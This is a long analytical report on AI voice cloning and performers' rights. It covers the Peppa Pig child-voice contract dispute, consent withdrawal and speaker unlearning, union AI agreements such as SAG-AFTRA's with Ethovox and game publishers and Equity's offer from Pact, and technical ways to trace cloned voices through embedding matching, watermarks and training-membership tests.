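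The letter did not name the series, but the trade publication Deadline identified it as *Peppa Pig*, according to The A.V. Club's *Peppa Pig in hot ham water*. Hasbro, which owns *Peppa Pig*, said it could not comment on specific negotiations or contracts. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*, it called the protection of child performers "part of our DNA" and promised to engage with the issue in a "responsible and transparent manner". As Walker noted, Hasbro did not deny that the letter was about its contracts. It also did not say whether it would drop the clause, and none of these reports gives an outcome. The letter had more than 900 signatures within days and 2,042 by early December, including that of Richard Ridings, the long-time voice of Daddy Pig.

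The agents did not quote the contract's exact terms. The A.V. Club wrote that Hasbro was believed to want "a blanket licence to capture, clone, train, or reuse a child's voice indefinitely", but the agents' letter used those words to describe what a parent's approval should never become. The agents described the clause as covering AI use within one franchise. That is narrower than the terms in Equity's warning, though a franchise as large as *Peppa Pig* includes many toys, games and adverts.

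Hasbro may have had a commercial reason to want such rights. In June it launched Sixth Wall, a studio that makes AI versions of its characters with the voice company ElevenLabs. Bleeding Cool, an entertainment news site, reported that businesses could license 12 characters, but that Peppa Pig appeared only in a demonstration. Hasbro said the studio would at first focus on business customers and products for people aged 13 and over. These facts don't show that Hasbro wanted the disputed clause for Sixth Wall.

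A parent may consent to the cloning of a six-year-old's voice, and the child then reaches adulthood with the clone already in use and no say in how it began. The clone also stays the same age. *Peppa Pig* regularly replaces its young actors, so a clone of one child could take roles from later child actors, whose parents had no part in the decision.

In their letter, the agents first ask for contracts involving a child's voice to be exempt from all AI use, but they end by rejecting contracts that take a child's voice rights "indefinitely and without limits". A two-year licence for a single talking toy would meet the second demand but not the first.

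A full exemption is stricter than most adult performers want, and it would rule out harmless uses such as repairing a muffled word. But unlike any consent form, it spares families from having to risk a child's job by refusing. A weaker rule could have licences for children's voices expire at 18 and let the performer, now an adult, decide whether to renew them. That would protect the performer's later career but would do little for a child whose parents felt they had to sign.

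### What withdrawal can remove

If a narrator agrees to AI use in 2024 and withdraws consent in 2026, the company can easily delete its copies of the recordings so that it can't train anything new on them. But any model already trained or clone already finished will keep working, and a client, an editor or a file transfer service may still have copies of the recordings.

Disabling the clone is usually easy as well. In zero-shot cloning, the performer's sample and speaker embedding are separate from the model, so the provider can delete them without affecting other customers. For a clone made by fine-tuning, the provider must delete the parameters it adjusted for that voice. Neither deletion removes audio that customers have already generated. Contracts can also delay withdrawal, as Ethovox's does for existing licences.

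Removing the narrator from a general model is much harder. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without that person's recordings. Suppose a model has 20,000 contributors and 1% of them withdraw each year. A developer that handled each of those 200 withdrawals separately would have to retrain the model about every other day. Collecting the withdrawals and leaving those recordings out of the next version would be far more practical.

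Completely retraining the model without the narrator's recordings would respect a refusal to take part in training, but it would not prevent cloning, because a user could still upload a short sample of the narrator's voice to the new model.

Speaker unlearning is an attempt to make a model unable to imitate chosen people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed a method for zero-shot systems in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They first have the original model read a script without the chosen speaker's sample, so it produces some other voice. They then train an adjusted model to produce that kind of output even when a user supplies the speaker's sample. The substitute voice varies, so there is no single replacement voice that could identify the speaker. In their experiments, the adjusted model no longer reproduced the chosen speakers but still cloned other people well.

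This would help a narrator more than deleting files, but it has limits. The developer needs recordings of the narrator to teach the model which voice to avoid, so people who want a model to forget them must first let the developer use their voices again. The change affects only one model, and anyone who has downloaded an earlier version can keep using it. The method might also block a customer who happens to sound like the narrator. Because it is designed to prevent imitation, it does not remove what the narrator's audiobooks taught the model about speech in general, so the narrator's work would still contribute to generic voices.

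### Renewed consent and models already trained

Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies seek explicit consent when a worker joins and again whenever the technology advances or working conditions change. The developer of the AI system would also have to seek consent. The interviewees had asked for more information and time to decide, and each request would give workers both. Because people tend to ignore notices, the researchers suggest using several channels, such as email and meetings. Workers who refused would be protected from penalties.

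But they would not let a later refusal undo an earlier agreement, or require a company to remove someone's work from a model it has already trained. They cite a rule in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. This makes practical sense, because a developer that might have to rebuild its model after any withdrawal could hardly rely on consent at all, and a small developer would suffer more than a large one.

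This still leaves the narrator with much less than a full right to withdraw. If a company trained a model in 2024 and the narrator refused in 2026, the company could go on selling the old model's speech and would only have to keep the recordings out of later models. Even that could have little effect, because the company could generate thousands of hours of speech with the old model and train a new one on it, which would carry over part of what the old model learned from the narrator's recordings. To prevent this, a renewal clause would have to cover both the recordings and any speech generated by models trained on them.

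The narrator also has less bargaining power the second time. Before training, the narrator can keep the recordings out of the product by refusing, but afterwards the company already has a working product and can wait, so it has little reason to offer a better fee.

Kyi and colleagues' exception for trained models makes much less sense for a clone fine-tuned on a single performer, because the provider can delete that clone without affecting other customers. A contract could therefore require the provider to delete such a clone soon after withdrawal, but set a fixed retirement date for a general model. A developer that expected to replace its model every two years would lose little by promising to retire it after three. The GDPR rule would not prevent either promise, since it concerns what a company did before the withdrawal.

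### Terms that would give performers a choice

The most useful protection for the assistant's voice actor would have been a clause allowing the company to use the voice only in the assistant and forbidding it to rent the voice to others. Sharma and colleagues warn that ambiguous contracts often allow resale or transfer, especially after corporate changes, so the clause should also cover a sale of the company. Training, cloning and each type of generated speech would need separate signatures, so that the performer could refuse one without losing the others.

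A time limit on consent reduces the harm from mistakes. The contract-checking software built by Zhou and colleagues suggested roughly one year for an audiobook narrator's voice. That may be too short for a video game, which can take several years to make and stay on sale for many more. A publisher could reasonably keep the finished dialogue in the game permanently, as it does with ordinary recordings, and lose only the right to generate new lines. The licence would lapse unless the performer agreed to renew it. Automatic renewal would leave performers having to remember every old contract.

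Freedom to refuse is the hardest of these terms to write into a contract, because a client who rejects an actor for saying no can always give another reason. Casting sites could ask performers about AI separately and hide the answer until the client has chosen someone. The client could then make an offer for the AI rights, but could not make them a condition of the recording job. This would not help when the clone is the whole product, as with a new digital assistant.

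Casting sites could also test whether such terms secure informed consent. They could randomly vary whether the box permitting AI use starts out ticked. If far fewer performers agreed when they had to tick the box themselves, many of those who agreed with a pre-ticked box had probably overlooked it. A few weeks later, researchers could give performers a list of possible uses and ask which ones they had allowed. Those who had given informed consent should do much better than chance.

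To measure how much work performers lose by refusing, a site could show their answers to some clients before casting and hide them from others. If performers who refused got fewer jobs only when clients could see their answers, refusing lost them work. Comparing performers who refuse with those who accept would be misleading, because successful performers can refuse more easily and would probably get more work anyway.

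An auditor could test withdrawal separately by uploading a performer's sample after the provider had promised to block it, then asking listeners to compare the output with the real voice. If the block worked, the output should sound no more like the performer than another person's voice does. Another person's voice scored 0.26 in the VIPBench test. The auditor would need to repeat the test after each update and with several samples, since a block that works on a clean studio recording may fail on a noisy podcast clip.

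## What union contracts secure and whom they leave out

Few voice actors can on their own demand separate signatures, time limits and named uses, but unions have won some of these terms. SAG-AFTRA signed agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Ethovox, in 2024. It negotiated terms on digital replicas with video game companies in 2025 and with film and television studios in 2026. In November 2026, its British counterpart, Equity, reached a deal with Pact, which represents British producers. The press reports on that deal were published before Equity's ballot closed on November 30, so they describe an offer rather than a contract in force.

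| Agreement | What consent covers | Pay | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replica Studios, 2024** | One game at a time, with limits on content | Often a further fee to extend a licence | Every use has a time limit |
| **Ethovox general model, 2024** | Training on the performer's recordings | At least $563 for the first hour, plus a share of 3.6% of revenue | Consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model |
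| **Ethovox clones** | One customer and project at a time | Union session rates | Existing customers keep their licences after the actor leaves |
| **US video games, 2025** | One game, or a named franchise | One session fee per 300 lines, or at least 7.5 times the minimum for speech generated during play | A strike suspends consent, except for speech generated during play |
| **US film and television, 2026** | Includes a replica's use in dubbing | General minimum rates rise 3% a year | The pay terms run to June 2030 |
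| **Equity and Pact, 2026 offer** | One project at a time | General minimum fees for the biggest films rise about 24% over three years | No replica may work during a strike if its use requires consent |

### Agreements with AI voice companies

SAG-AFTRA announced its agreement with Replica Studios in January 2024 and published the full terms after members complained, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*. Actors could find out which game a use was for before approving it. They could also rule out profanity, sexual situations, and religious, political or controversial material. The agreement covered only scripted lines in video games, so a game that generated dialogue during play would have needed separate terms. The union called the deal experimental and limited it to one year.

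The contract's most useful term was the time limit on every use. A company that wanted more time had to ask the actor again and often pay again, which is much better than a perpetual grant of rights.

Narrativ, an online platform where performers license clones for audio adverts, gives them even closer control. Under its agreement with SAG-AFTRA, a performer reviews the advertiser's offer and approves every use. Such case-by-case approval suits a short advert better than a game with thousands of lines.

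SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) covers the training of a general model on many people's recordings. According to SAG-AFTRA's accompanying Q&A (2024), no contributor's voice will be identifiable in the model's speech. Contributors still receive a session fee and at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from the model, shared among them according to the hours of audio each supplied. To use an existing recording, such as an old audiobook, Ethovox needs the performer's written consent and must pay at least a one-hour session fee plus the same share of revenue.

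Ethovox's agreement with the union is the clearest evidence that a developer can ask performers for permission to train on their voices, and pay them for it, even when listeners will never recognise them. Ethovox also has to send the union quarterly reports on the model's revenue and allow an audit on request. If a payment is very late, penalties can double the amount due.

Performers cannot withdraw their recordings from the general model while Ethovox uses it. If the company sells the model, their consent lapses until the buyer takes on the same obligations and SAG-AFTRA accepts the buyer's signature. A contract between one actor and one company rarely includes this protection, although a sale is one of the most likely ways for recordings to reach someone the actor never agreed to deal with.

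Ethovox has a separate agreement with each actor for clones made from the general model, which it quotes in its entry on the NAVA pledge. An actor can leave with 30 days' notice, but customers keep any licences and sub-licences the actor has already approved. If an actor approved a five-year licence and left after one year, the customer could keep using the clone for the other four.

The union's Ethovox agreement was due to expire on October 31, 2025 unless the two sides extended it. By its own terms it is also "non-citable and non-precedential", so SAG-AFTRA cannot use the 3.6% share as a precedent in talks with a larger developer. Ethovox, which voice actors own, and Replica Studios both signed voluntarily, but the game publishers were much harder to persuade.

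### What the video game strike was about

SAG-AFTRA's previous video game contract was due to end in November 2022. The two sides extended it while they negotiated, but failed to agree on a new one, and the union went on strike on July 26, 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI* names Electronic Arts, Activision, Take-Two and Disney among the companies involved. During the strike, members could not act for these companies or authorise the use of their own voices. Studios that accepted certain AI terms could sign interim agreements and keep working.

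By the following May, the remaining disputes were about details that determine how much a consent clause protects performers. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) sets out both sides' wording and explains it to members. According to the union, the employers at first offered AI protections only for new performances, but later agreed to cover replicas made from any work recorded under the video game contract, whatever its date. This was a major concession because publishers already hold years of recordings by the same actors.

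The union also wanted performers to be able to suspend their consent during a strike, so that employers could not use a clone of a striking actor's voice to produce new dialogue. The employers were willing to agree if performers first repaid part of what they had received for the replica, which the union said could come to $6,000 or more per game.

Another dispute was over a buyout. The employers wanted the option of paying at least six times scale, the union's minimum session pay, for unlimited dialogue from a clone over three years. The union pointed out that companies would use this option only when it saved them money, even if the sum may sound generous when most performers do fewer than about seven sessions on a game. A company that needed forty sessions' worth of dialogue would take the buyout and pay for six, while one that needed only two would pay for two.

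This is a good argument against an optional buyout, as long as companies can roughly predict how much dialogue they need. A few stars might negotiate a higher price, but the option would mostly reduce pay for leading roles and do nothing for minor ones. The rejected proposal was useful in one respect, because a company that did not renew after three years could keep the lines it had already generated but could not make new ones.

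Finally, the two sides disagreed about prompts, the instructions a user gives an AI system. The employers accepted some obligations if someone at a studio prompted a system with a performer's name, but not if they used the name of a character the studio owned. A studio might therefore ask for a famous character and get the actor's recognisable voice without taking on those obligations. The union wanted the same obligations to apply whenever a company intentionally produced a recognisable performance, whatever the prompt.

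### What the strike changed

On May 9, the employers presented their *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which SAG-AFTRA published. It seems to drop the six-times buyout and the repayment condition but let companies finish generating dialogue they had already paid for. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in June, and the union suspended the strike. Members approved the contract on July 9 with 95% in favour, according to FKKS's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. The contract runs until October 31, 2028.

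Performers won the right to suspend consent during a strike, which GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* lists among the main gains. Slator notes that performers can't do this once a game uses their clone to generate speech in real time, as when a character chats with a player. Companies can also use ordinary recordings made before a strike, but the real-time exception lets them keep producing new performances during one.

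Consent now requires a separate signature and a reasonably specific description of the use. Employers must tell performers whether the clone will speak in real time and whether the role involves profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs. They generally cannot get consent for future games when they hire a performer, but they can get it for other games in a named franchise if they describe the intended use and agree on pay for each game. In May 2025, the union complained that the two sides had not defined "franchise". A loose definition could let a company get consent for many games while the performer still needs the first job.

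For scripted dialogue, the performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines the clone generates, at about ten words a line. A grunt or a monster noise also counts as a line. For real-time speech, the company pays at least 7.5 times scale, however much speech the clone generates.

Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used the replica and how it calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The union had asked for disclosure of both the amount of material and the payment, because an actor who knows only the fee can't tell how much speech it covers. It also argued that performers could hardly check this themselves in games with hundreds of hours of play.

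The remedies are weaker than those in the Ethovox agreement. In May 2025, both sides had provisionally accepted that an arbitrator in a dispute over the AI terms could award only money, whereas an arbitrator in an Ethovox dispute can also order the company to stop doing something. Damages may be a poor substitute for removing a clone that is performing scenes the actor refused.

### Replicas and voices outside the full protections

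A recording's origin affects how much the performer can demand. The full protections apply to replicas made mainly from work under the video game contract. If a company makes a replica from other material, such as a podcast interview, it still needs the performer's consent in most cases, but the performer has to negotiate the price. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a guide by a New York law firm, says the contract sets a minimum price for such a replica only if it speaks in real time. The firm expects the potential savings to attract more producers.

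The game company does not need to ask the performer if it gets the replica from another firm that the performer has authorised to supply it. SAG-AFTRA warned members that any clone they licensed elsewhere could appear in a union game without being subject to the contract. An actor who signs a broad licence with a voice platform could therefore compete with their own clone for union work, at a price the platform has set. The actor can still refuse if the platform's terms let them approve each game, as the Replica Studios agreement does.

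Companies can also use a performer's replica without consent for temporary dialogue during a game's development, if the performer has already worked on the franchise. They pay one minimum session fee. The union objected that companies might use this exception during a strike, when they would otherwise have to find someone willing to record the temporary dialogue.

Generic voices have hardly any protection. According to Davis+Gilbert, a performance appears to be exempt if it is not "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. In their final offer, the employers acknowledged that generative AI could affect employment, but they set no fee for using a generic voice and did not require companies to hire a human. The offer also gave performers no right to refuse to have a general model trained on their work, and neither law firm mentions such a right in the final contract. The report that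 Capcom rejected a union contract barring AI training on *Mega Man* recordings may therefore overstate what the standard contract offers.

SAG-AFTRA has won stronger protection against AI training in advertising, where the union says its 2025 contract forbids companies from training AI on performers' data without consent. An actor may therefore be able to keep their work in an advert out of a training dataset but have no equivalent right over their work in a game.

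### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

During the strike, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees collective bargaining, over the AI clone of Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. James Earl Jones's family had approved the clone. The complaint named Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, and said the company had replaced human work with an AI voice without notifying the union or giving it a chance to bargain.

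The union had taken this position in March 2023, well before the game added Vader, when SAG-AFTRA declared that employers must bargain with it before seeking replica rights in individual performers' contracts. On this view, Jones's family could make decisions about his voice but not set the terms on which a clone might replace the other actors who had played Vader in games.

The 2025 contract covers performers whose voices are cloned, but not those who lose work to the clones. A company that wants to clone a dead actor's voice generally needs permission from the actor's representative, unless the actor gave it while alive, and there is a minimum price for real-time speech. The payment is for the copied voice, so an impressionist who used to match that voice gets nothing when the clone takes their job. The union can therefore have reason to complain about a clone even if it is fully licensed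 and the copied performer is satisfied.

### Film, television and animation

The 2026 film and television contract goes further on generic voices by requiring producers to bargain before using a synthetic performer in a human role. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that a synthetic performer and a replica can do much the same things. But only a replica requires producers to get a union member's consent and pay them.

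According to *AI and the creative industries*, an article by the British law firm Wiggin, the contract also covers replicas made without scanning the performer and requires consent before a replica is used to dub a performance into another language. Producers must protect replicas from unauthorised access, use and copying. The coverage of replicas made without scanning matters most to performers with a large body of existing work, since a company may not need them in the studio.

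Animation contracts affect many more voice actors. SAG-AFTRA negotiated its first AI protections for animation voiceover in March 2024. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members approved new agreements for television and basic cable animation at the end of October.

In Britain, Equity had promised to "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", and its members had voted for possible industrial action. Under the Pact offer, producers could get permission only for a specific project, not "blanket consent" to a replica, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). They also could not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". How much the strike restriction protects performers depends on which uses need no consent. A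 rule worded like this would not cover temporary dialogue for a franchise in American video games, which needs no consent.

Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, called the AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (quoted in Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). The reported terms support a narrower claim. Their ban on blanket consent is stricter than the American franchise exception, but the reports mention no payment for training and no audit like Ethovox's. Nearly 8,000 members are entitled to vote, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The offer covers their film and television work, so it would not help them when they narrate audiobooks.

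### How far the contracts deliver the three Cs

Bargaining has made the most progress on consent to recognisable clones. Under most of these agreements, one signature no longer lets a company use a voice in any product for ever. Requiring a description of the use also gives performers some control that consent alone would not guarantee. The franchise exception and the rules on real-time speech are the largest remaining gaps for actors the contracts cover.

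Progress on pay is more uneven. A game company pays more when a clone speaks more scripted lines, and Ethovox pays more when its general model earns more. But a game company can pay a fixed fee for unlimited speech from a clone that talks to players in real time. In May 2025, the union said it had made concessions on real-time speech because employers might find it too difficult and costly to switch the feature off. It had also given up its demand for annual payments.

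Credit has received far less attention. The Ethovox agreement and the AI terms in the employers' final video game offer don't require anyone to name the actor behind a clone or tell the audience that it is a clone. When SAG-AFTRA announced the Ethovox agreement, it described the agreement's requirements as informed consent, compensation and control. Putting these ahead of credit is sensible for a union with limited bargaining power, but a credit would cost a game company almost nothing and could help an actor get the next job.

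### Performers outside the agreements

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A business that hires a narrator for a training video through Voice123 usually has no agreement with SAG-AFTRA, and neither does an author looking for a cheap audiobook. Most casting through online marketplaces takes place without such an agreement.

Non-union actors can copy some of the union's wording, such as the requirements for a separate signature, a one-year limit and a description of each use, and a client who values their work may agree. Other protections need an organisation to back them. A lone narrator is unlikely to persuade a developer to let them inspect its accounts, and suspending one clone during a strike achieves little if hundreds of others remain in use. Even a good clause may be useless if the actor can't afford to enforce it.

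The 2026 film contract lets an American actor refuse to have a replica speak Spanish, but it gives no say to the Spanish performer who would otherwise have dubbed the role. That performer has to rely on a local union, if one exists and has an agreement with the dubbing studio.

SAG-AFTRA has tried to extend its coverage of dubbing within its own market. Slator reports that in November 2024 the union introduced a contract for games originally written in other languages and owned outside the United States. Producers sign it for one project at a time, so its reach depends on how many choose to sign. The Ethovox agreement is also limited to the United States.

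### Why freelancers cannot simply bargain together

Competition law generally treats a self-employed person as a business, so if non-union actors negotiated as a group, a regulator could treat them as a cartel. It could do the same to the hundred actors if they set a minimum price for clones. A joint refusal to accept AI clauses could also count as an unlawful boycott.

The law exempts employees because an individual worker has little power against an employer. SAG-AFTRA's contracts bring performers into the employment system. Both the Ethovox agreement and the employers' video game proposal treat the covered payments as wages, and Ethovox must withhold tax from them. An actor can be an employee on a union job in the morning and do almost identical work as a freelancer recording for an online client in the afternoon, but only the morning's client has to deal with the union.

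In *FNV Kunsten* (2014), the European Court of Justice considered a collective agreement that set minimum fees for freelance musicians who stood in for members of Dutch orchestras. The court held that competition law could apply to genuinely self-employed musicians, but not to those who were self-employed in name only and worked much like employees. A voice actor with many clients and a home studio would find it hard to qualify as an employee under that test.

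The European Commission has been more lenient since 2022, when it said in guidelines that it would not act against collective agreements between self-employed people who work alone and clients with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. This could help actors negotiate with a large game publisher or audiobook company, but it would do less for those whose clients are mostly small businesses and self-published authors.

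In 2004, Ireland's competition authority objected to an agreement between the actors' union and advertising agencies that set fees for self-employed performers. In 2017, the Irish parliament changed the law to let voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists bargain collectively. A union there can now negotiate AI terms for freelance voice actors without first showing that they are really employees.

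## Whether a synthetic voice can be traced to the performers behind it

A performer who wins the right to a credit still needs someone to establish whose voice or recordings a company has used. How hard this is depends on whether the credit names the person a clone imitates, lists everyone whose recordings trained a model, or estimates how much each of them contributed to a particular piece of speech.

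### Three meanings of credit

Identifying the performer behind a voice clone requires only a record of whose sample was used. The clone's maker knows this or can ask, and the name then has to stay with every file the clone produces. Analysing the audio is necessary only if the record is missing or false.

To list everyone in a training set, a developer has to know who is speaking in each recording. The software that prepares crawled audio can separate the voices of two podcast guests, but it doesn't identify them by name. Listing the recordings themselves would be easier, and narrators could then search the list for their audiobooks' titles.

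Estimating how much each performer contributed to a synthetic voice is much harder. Researchers call this training data attribution, which *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) defines as finding the training items that causally influenced an output. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without one performer's recordings, generate the same speech again and measure the difference. Repeating this for each of 20,000 performers would take 20,000 extra training runs.

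### Matching a clone to a voice actor

When there is no record, the obvious way to trace a synthetic voice is to compare it with recordings of known performers. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this on 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Kato cut about 63 hours of recordings, mostly samples published by the actors' agencies, into 56,568 clips of three to four seconds. Software reduced each clip to a speaker embedding and looked for the most similar clip in the collection. If that clip belonged to a different actor, the identification was wrong.

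The best combination of models misidentified about 2.6% of clips when the matching clip could come from the same recording. Clips from one recording share a microphone, a room and often a character, which makes them easy to match. When Kato required the matching clip to come from a different recording, the error rose to 13.0%. The higher figure is more realistic, since an investigator would rarely have another part of the same recording.

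Voice actors are hard to tell apart partly because each can sound like several people. On one measure, the error rate for voice actors was about 23 times that for professional speakers reading in a neutral voice. Adding whispered and falsetto speech to the comparison group reduced the ratio to about 2.6. Kato also tried several ways of rescoring the matches, and none removed the remaining errors.

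The person a clone imitates may not be in the collection, so the software needs a threshold, a minimum similarity below which it reports no match. Kato first set it where missed matches and false matches were equally common for real recordings. With a general English model, the software then missed 32% of the clones that a system called Seed-VC had made of actors in the collection. Kato also cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not in the collection, and the software wrongly matched about half of those clones to someone who was.

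Changing the threshold can't prevent both missed clones and false matches. Suppose a clone of actor A scores 0.55 for similarity to A, while a clone of an outsider scores 0.60 for similarity to actor B. A threshold of 0.50 catches the first clone but wrongly matches the second to B. A threshold of 0.65 avoids the false match but misses the clone of A, and one of 0.58 gets both wrong. Such overlaps are common because the actors' voices have similar embeddings, and because synthetic speech produces slightly different embeddings from real speech, even when it preserves the speaker's identity.

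A model trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, as Kato's results for Seed-VC show:

| | General English model | Model trained on voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| **First threshold:** clones of enrolled actors recognised | 68% | 82% |
| **First threshold:** clones of enrolled actors matched to someone else | 19% | 1.5% |
| **First threshold:** clones of outsiders matched to an enrolled actor | 54% | 14% |
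| **Strict threshold:** clones of enrolled actors recognised | 14% | 57% |
| **Strict threshold:** clones of enrolled actors matched to someone else | 0.3% | 0% |

The specialised model also removed a large gap in error rates between women's and men's clips. The general model misidentified 24.5% of women's clips and 6.3% of men's, while the specialised model misidentified 2.1% and 2.9%. But the specialised model still got 13.9% of clips wrong across different recordings, slightly more than the best combination of models. Its developers had trained it on nearly seven million clips from commercial visual novels, a type of story-based game, without the voice actors' consent. Kato recommends training a replacement on recordings that actors have agreed to supply.

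Even the better model would be risky to use for automatic credit or takedowns. At the error rate in the Seed-VC test, a website that checked 10,000 clones of people outside the collection would wrongly link about 1,400 of them to an enrolled actor. Kato also generated 60 generic voices from written descriptions. The general model matched ten of them to real actors, and the specialised model matched seven. The two models never flagged the same voice, so most of these matches were probably coincidences. A company could license one actor's voice, credit that actor correctly and still face a complaint from another who sounds similar.

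The task is easier when an actor suspects a particular clone, because the software has to compare the clip with only one person. In this kind of test, it recognised 93–99% of clones of the actor being checked. It also wrongly matched 8–43% of clones to the other actor they most resembled, who is the person most likely to complain. Kato therefore wants people to review the matches, although listeners make mistakes too. In a Japanese experiment Kato cites, 56% of an online performer's regular viewers accepted someone else's voice as that performer's. A match is a good reason to ask a company for its records, but by itself it is poor proof that the actor's voice was cloned.

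### Watermarks and provenance records

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by watermarking the speech it generates with a signal that software can detect but listeners can't hear. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that gives each registered user a different code, so that the company can tell which model produced a recording and who requested it. To identify the performer, the company would also need a record of whose voice sample the user supplied.

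Watermarks usually survive ordinary compression but not always the neural codecs that speech models use. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested AudioSeal, a leading watermark, with a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked speech. The detector found every watermark after MP3 compression, but only 1–2% after four of the neural codecs, about the rate expected by chance. It found them all after a fifth neural codec, DAC.

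Juvela then trained a new watermark to withstand two of the difficult codecs. The detector found it in 63–84% of recordings after each of the four codecs that had defeated AudioSeal, but in only 22% after three randomly chosen codecs in a row. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that another new method had a detection rate of at least 96% after DAC but 7% after a codec called TiCodec. Because detection varies this much between codecs, someone who wants to remove a watermark can try several.

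A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that states where the file came from. Records that follow C2PA, an industry standard, could name the performer, and a valid signature would show who had vouched for that information. But Kato points out that converting a file to another format routinely strips the record, and that a missing record proves nothing. Someone who clones a narrator's voice without permission is also unlikely to attach an honest record.

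In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang (2026) audited 113 synthetic speech recordings totaling about an hour and a half. Every recording had a transcript and a checklist of facts, but Chang still could not establish exactly what had produced each one, because the records used model names that could refer to different versions over time and did not note which speech system and code had made each clip. A company that wants to credit performers would need to save the version of the clone along with the performer's name.

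Without a watermark or a record, software can still try to identify the system that produced a clip. *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) ranks written descriptions of speech systems by how well they fit a clip. The correct system scores 1 if ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The average was 0.584 for systems new to the software. A performer could use this method to work out which company to ask, but not to establish whose voice is in the clip. *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models* (2026) illustrates the difference by trying to tell apart four speech systems trained on the same woman's recordings.

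### Detecting use in training

Watermarks on generated speech do not identify the recordings used to train the model. A provenance record could, but only if the developer chose to list them. If the developer will not disclose them, researchers have two promising tests, but they have so far tried these only on fine-tuned models.

In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model was trained on a performer's voice. They give the model a recording of the performer with its transcript, ask it to speak the same words, and compare the speaker embeddings of the original and the copy. Any good system can imitate the sample, but one trained on the performer's voice should come slightly closer. The test needs no access to the model's parameters, so a performer or an outside auditor could run it through a public service.

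A test for telling which speakers a model had trained on scored between 0.84 and nearly 1 across three speech systems, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With a single recording, the test detected about 47% of the speakers used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With seven to nine recordings, it detected about 95%. Most voice actors could supply that many from their public samples.

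A developer can defeat the test with a training method that limits how much the model learns from any one recording. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the test almost to guesswork, though it usually made the audio sound somewhat worse. They fine-tuned each model on no more than 5,000 clips from at most 50 speakers. There is no comparable evidence that the test would work for a narrator who suspects that a company used one of their audiobooks among millions of hours of recordings.

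The other approach requires the performer to prepare in advance. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a watermark into recordings before anyone trains on them. They call it "radioactive" because a model fine-tuned on the marked recordings learns to reproduce the mark in its own speech. They fine-tuned three audio generation models on 2,500 marked recordings, and the detector could find the mark in each model's output. An earlier watermark of this kind worked only with the few speakers its makers had trained it on.

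This would be strong evidence that a company had used the recordings, but only for new work, not for the audiobooks and games that performers have already released. The method also regenerates the whole recording to insert the mark, so the result differs more from the original than with other watermarks, and a client who has paid for a careful performance may object. Like the first test, the method has not yet been shown to work when marked recordings make up a tiny part of a huge collection.

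The mark could in principle also identify the performer, since it holds 32 bits, enough for more than four billion codes. In one test, Li and colleagues passed marked speech through a neural codec and still detected the mark in 70% of recordings. But they recovered only 54% of the bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. After such processing, an investigator could often tell that speech had been marked but couldn't read the code well enough to identify the performer.

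Neither test measures how much a performer contributed. One shortcut is to make a model unlearn a piece of generated speech and see which training recordings it then handles worse, since those recordings presumably influenced the speech most. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* reports that earlier versions of this method rely on approximations and are sensitive to their settings, and improves on them. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes basing musicians' pay on such estimates, and simplifies the problem by scoring each musician's whole catalogue instead of each song. For speech, Chang argues that even with perfect provenance records, researchers would also need saved training runs and evidence of what changes when they alter the data.

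Even with better methods, somebody would have to decide how to divide credit fairly, because no measurement can settle that. Suppose two narrators in a training set sound almost identical. Removing either one changes the model very little, because it can learn the same things from the other, so both would get almost no credit. Yet removing both might make the model noticeably worse. For general speech models, listing the recordings is therefore much more realistic than giving every narrator a percentage.

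### Why some workers refuse credit

Some people would not want a credit even if tracing worked perfectly. Kyi and colleagues heard from creative workers who thought that their names would mean nothing to the public or that the credit belonged to their employer.

Others did not want to be held responsible for what a model might produce. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work. An industrial designer compared herself to the inventor of Keurig coffee machines, who came to regret the waste they caused. Kyi and colleagues conclude that credit "may do more harm than good" in such cases.

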